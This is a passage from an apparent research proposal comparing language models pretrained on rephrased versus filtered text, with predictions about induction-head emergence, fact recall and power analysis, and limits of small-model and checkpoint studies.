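| When induction heads emerge | The rephrased and filtered arms differ by less than 50 percent | One arm needs more than 1.5 times as many tokens |
| How fast induction scores grow | Growth is slower in the arm whose text repeats token pairs less often and less reliably | The less repetitive arm grows as fast or faster |
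| Where recall happens | Patching has clear effects at the subject's last token and at the final token in both arms | In one arm, patching the subject has no more effect than a random control, for facts known equally well |
| Recall with two wordings | The mixture answers more new questions about planted facts than the repeats arm | The mixture does no better |
| Recall from rewrites alone | The rephrased and filtered arms do about equally well | Either arm leads by as much as the mixture leads the repeats arm |

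To support the first prediction, the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in timing has to lie within 50 percent. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a weak experiment would also find none. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 16 percent, the interval extends about 23 percent on either side of the estimate, so the experiment is large enough to test this.

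To test the second prediction, researchers should count repetition in each corpus before training any models, so that they can't later choose a measure of repetition that fits the result. The prediction also applies to the second generator, whose rewrites may be more or less repetitive than generator A's. If heads developed at different speeds in two arms with equal repetition, some other property of the text would have to be the cause.

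The prediction about two wordings is the riskiest. Using several wordings made a large difference in the biography experiments, but Lee, Huang and colleagues found that plain paraphrases were no better than repeats when they resumed pretraining with its original settings. The last prediction depends on this one. If the number of wordings drives recall, replacing each page with one rewrite should change little, because a fact on 16 pages still has 16 wordings. If the rephrased arm did much better, the encyclopedic style or the order of the facts would explain the result better than the number of wordings.

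The evidence doesn't support a firm prediction about how much each model relies on its induction heads. Sabry and Belz found that models trained on natural text relied on them more at only one size, so this measure should be reported as exploratory.

### Small models and public checkpoints

A result at 1 billion parameters may not hold for larger models. Lee, Huang and colleagues found that rewrites in other genres barely helped a 1-billion-parameter model but clearly helped a 7-billion-parameter one, and Kang and colleagues predict from their curves that pure rephrased text becomes less useful as models grow. Model size may also affect when mechanisms emerge. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of size on when induction heads emerge, but Trott reports that larger models develop attention to the preceding token, the first step of the induction circuit, earlier, faster and more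 strongly.

Training the filtered and rephrased arms at two more sizes would show whether a difference grows or shrinks with model size. Each run would need about a sixth of the original compute at 160 million parameters and seven times as much at 7 billion. Few groups could run five seeds of each arm at the larger size. With three seeds, the comparison could detect only differences of about three standard deviations or more, which might be enough for timing but probably not for recall.

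Comparing public checkpoints takes less compute than pretraining new models, but it can answer only part of the question. Aoyama and colleagues studied when induction heads emerge and found that only Pythia had early enough checkpoints. The first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which point the heads have probably formed. Models from different developers also differ in much more than their training text, and Wilam notes that only designs that vary one factor at a time can isolate the cause of a difference.

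Further training a public model, as Gupte and colleagues did, takes less compute than training from scratch and lets researchers control the added text. It could show whether rephrased text weakens or rearranges circuits that a model already has, but not whether those circuits would have formed in a model trained on rephrased text from the start.
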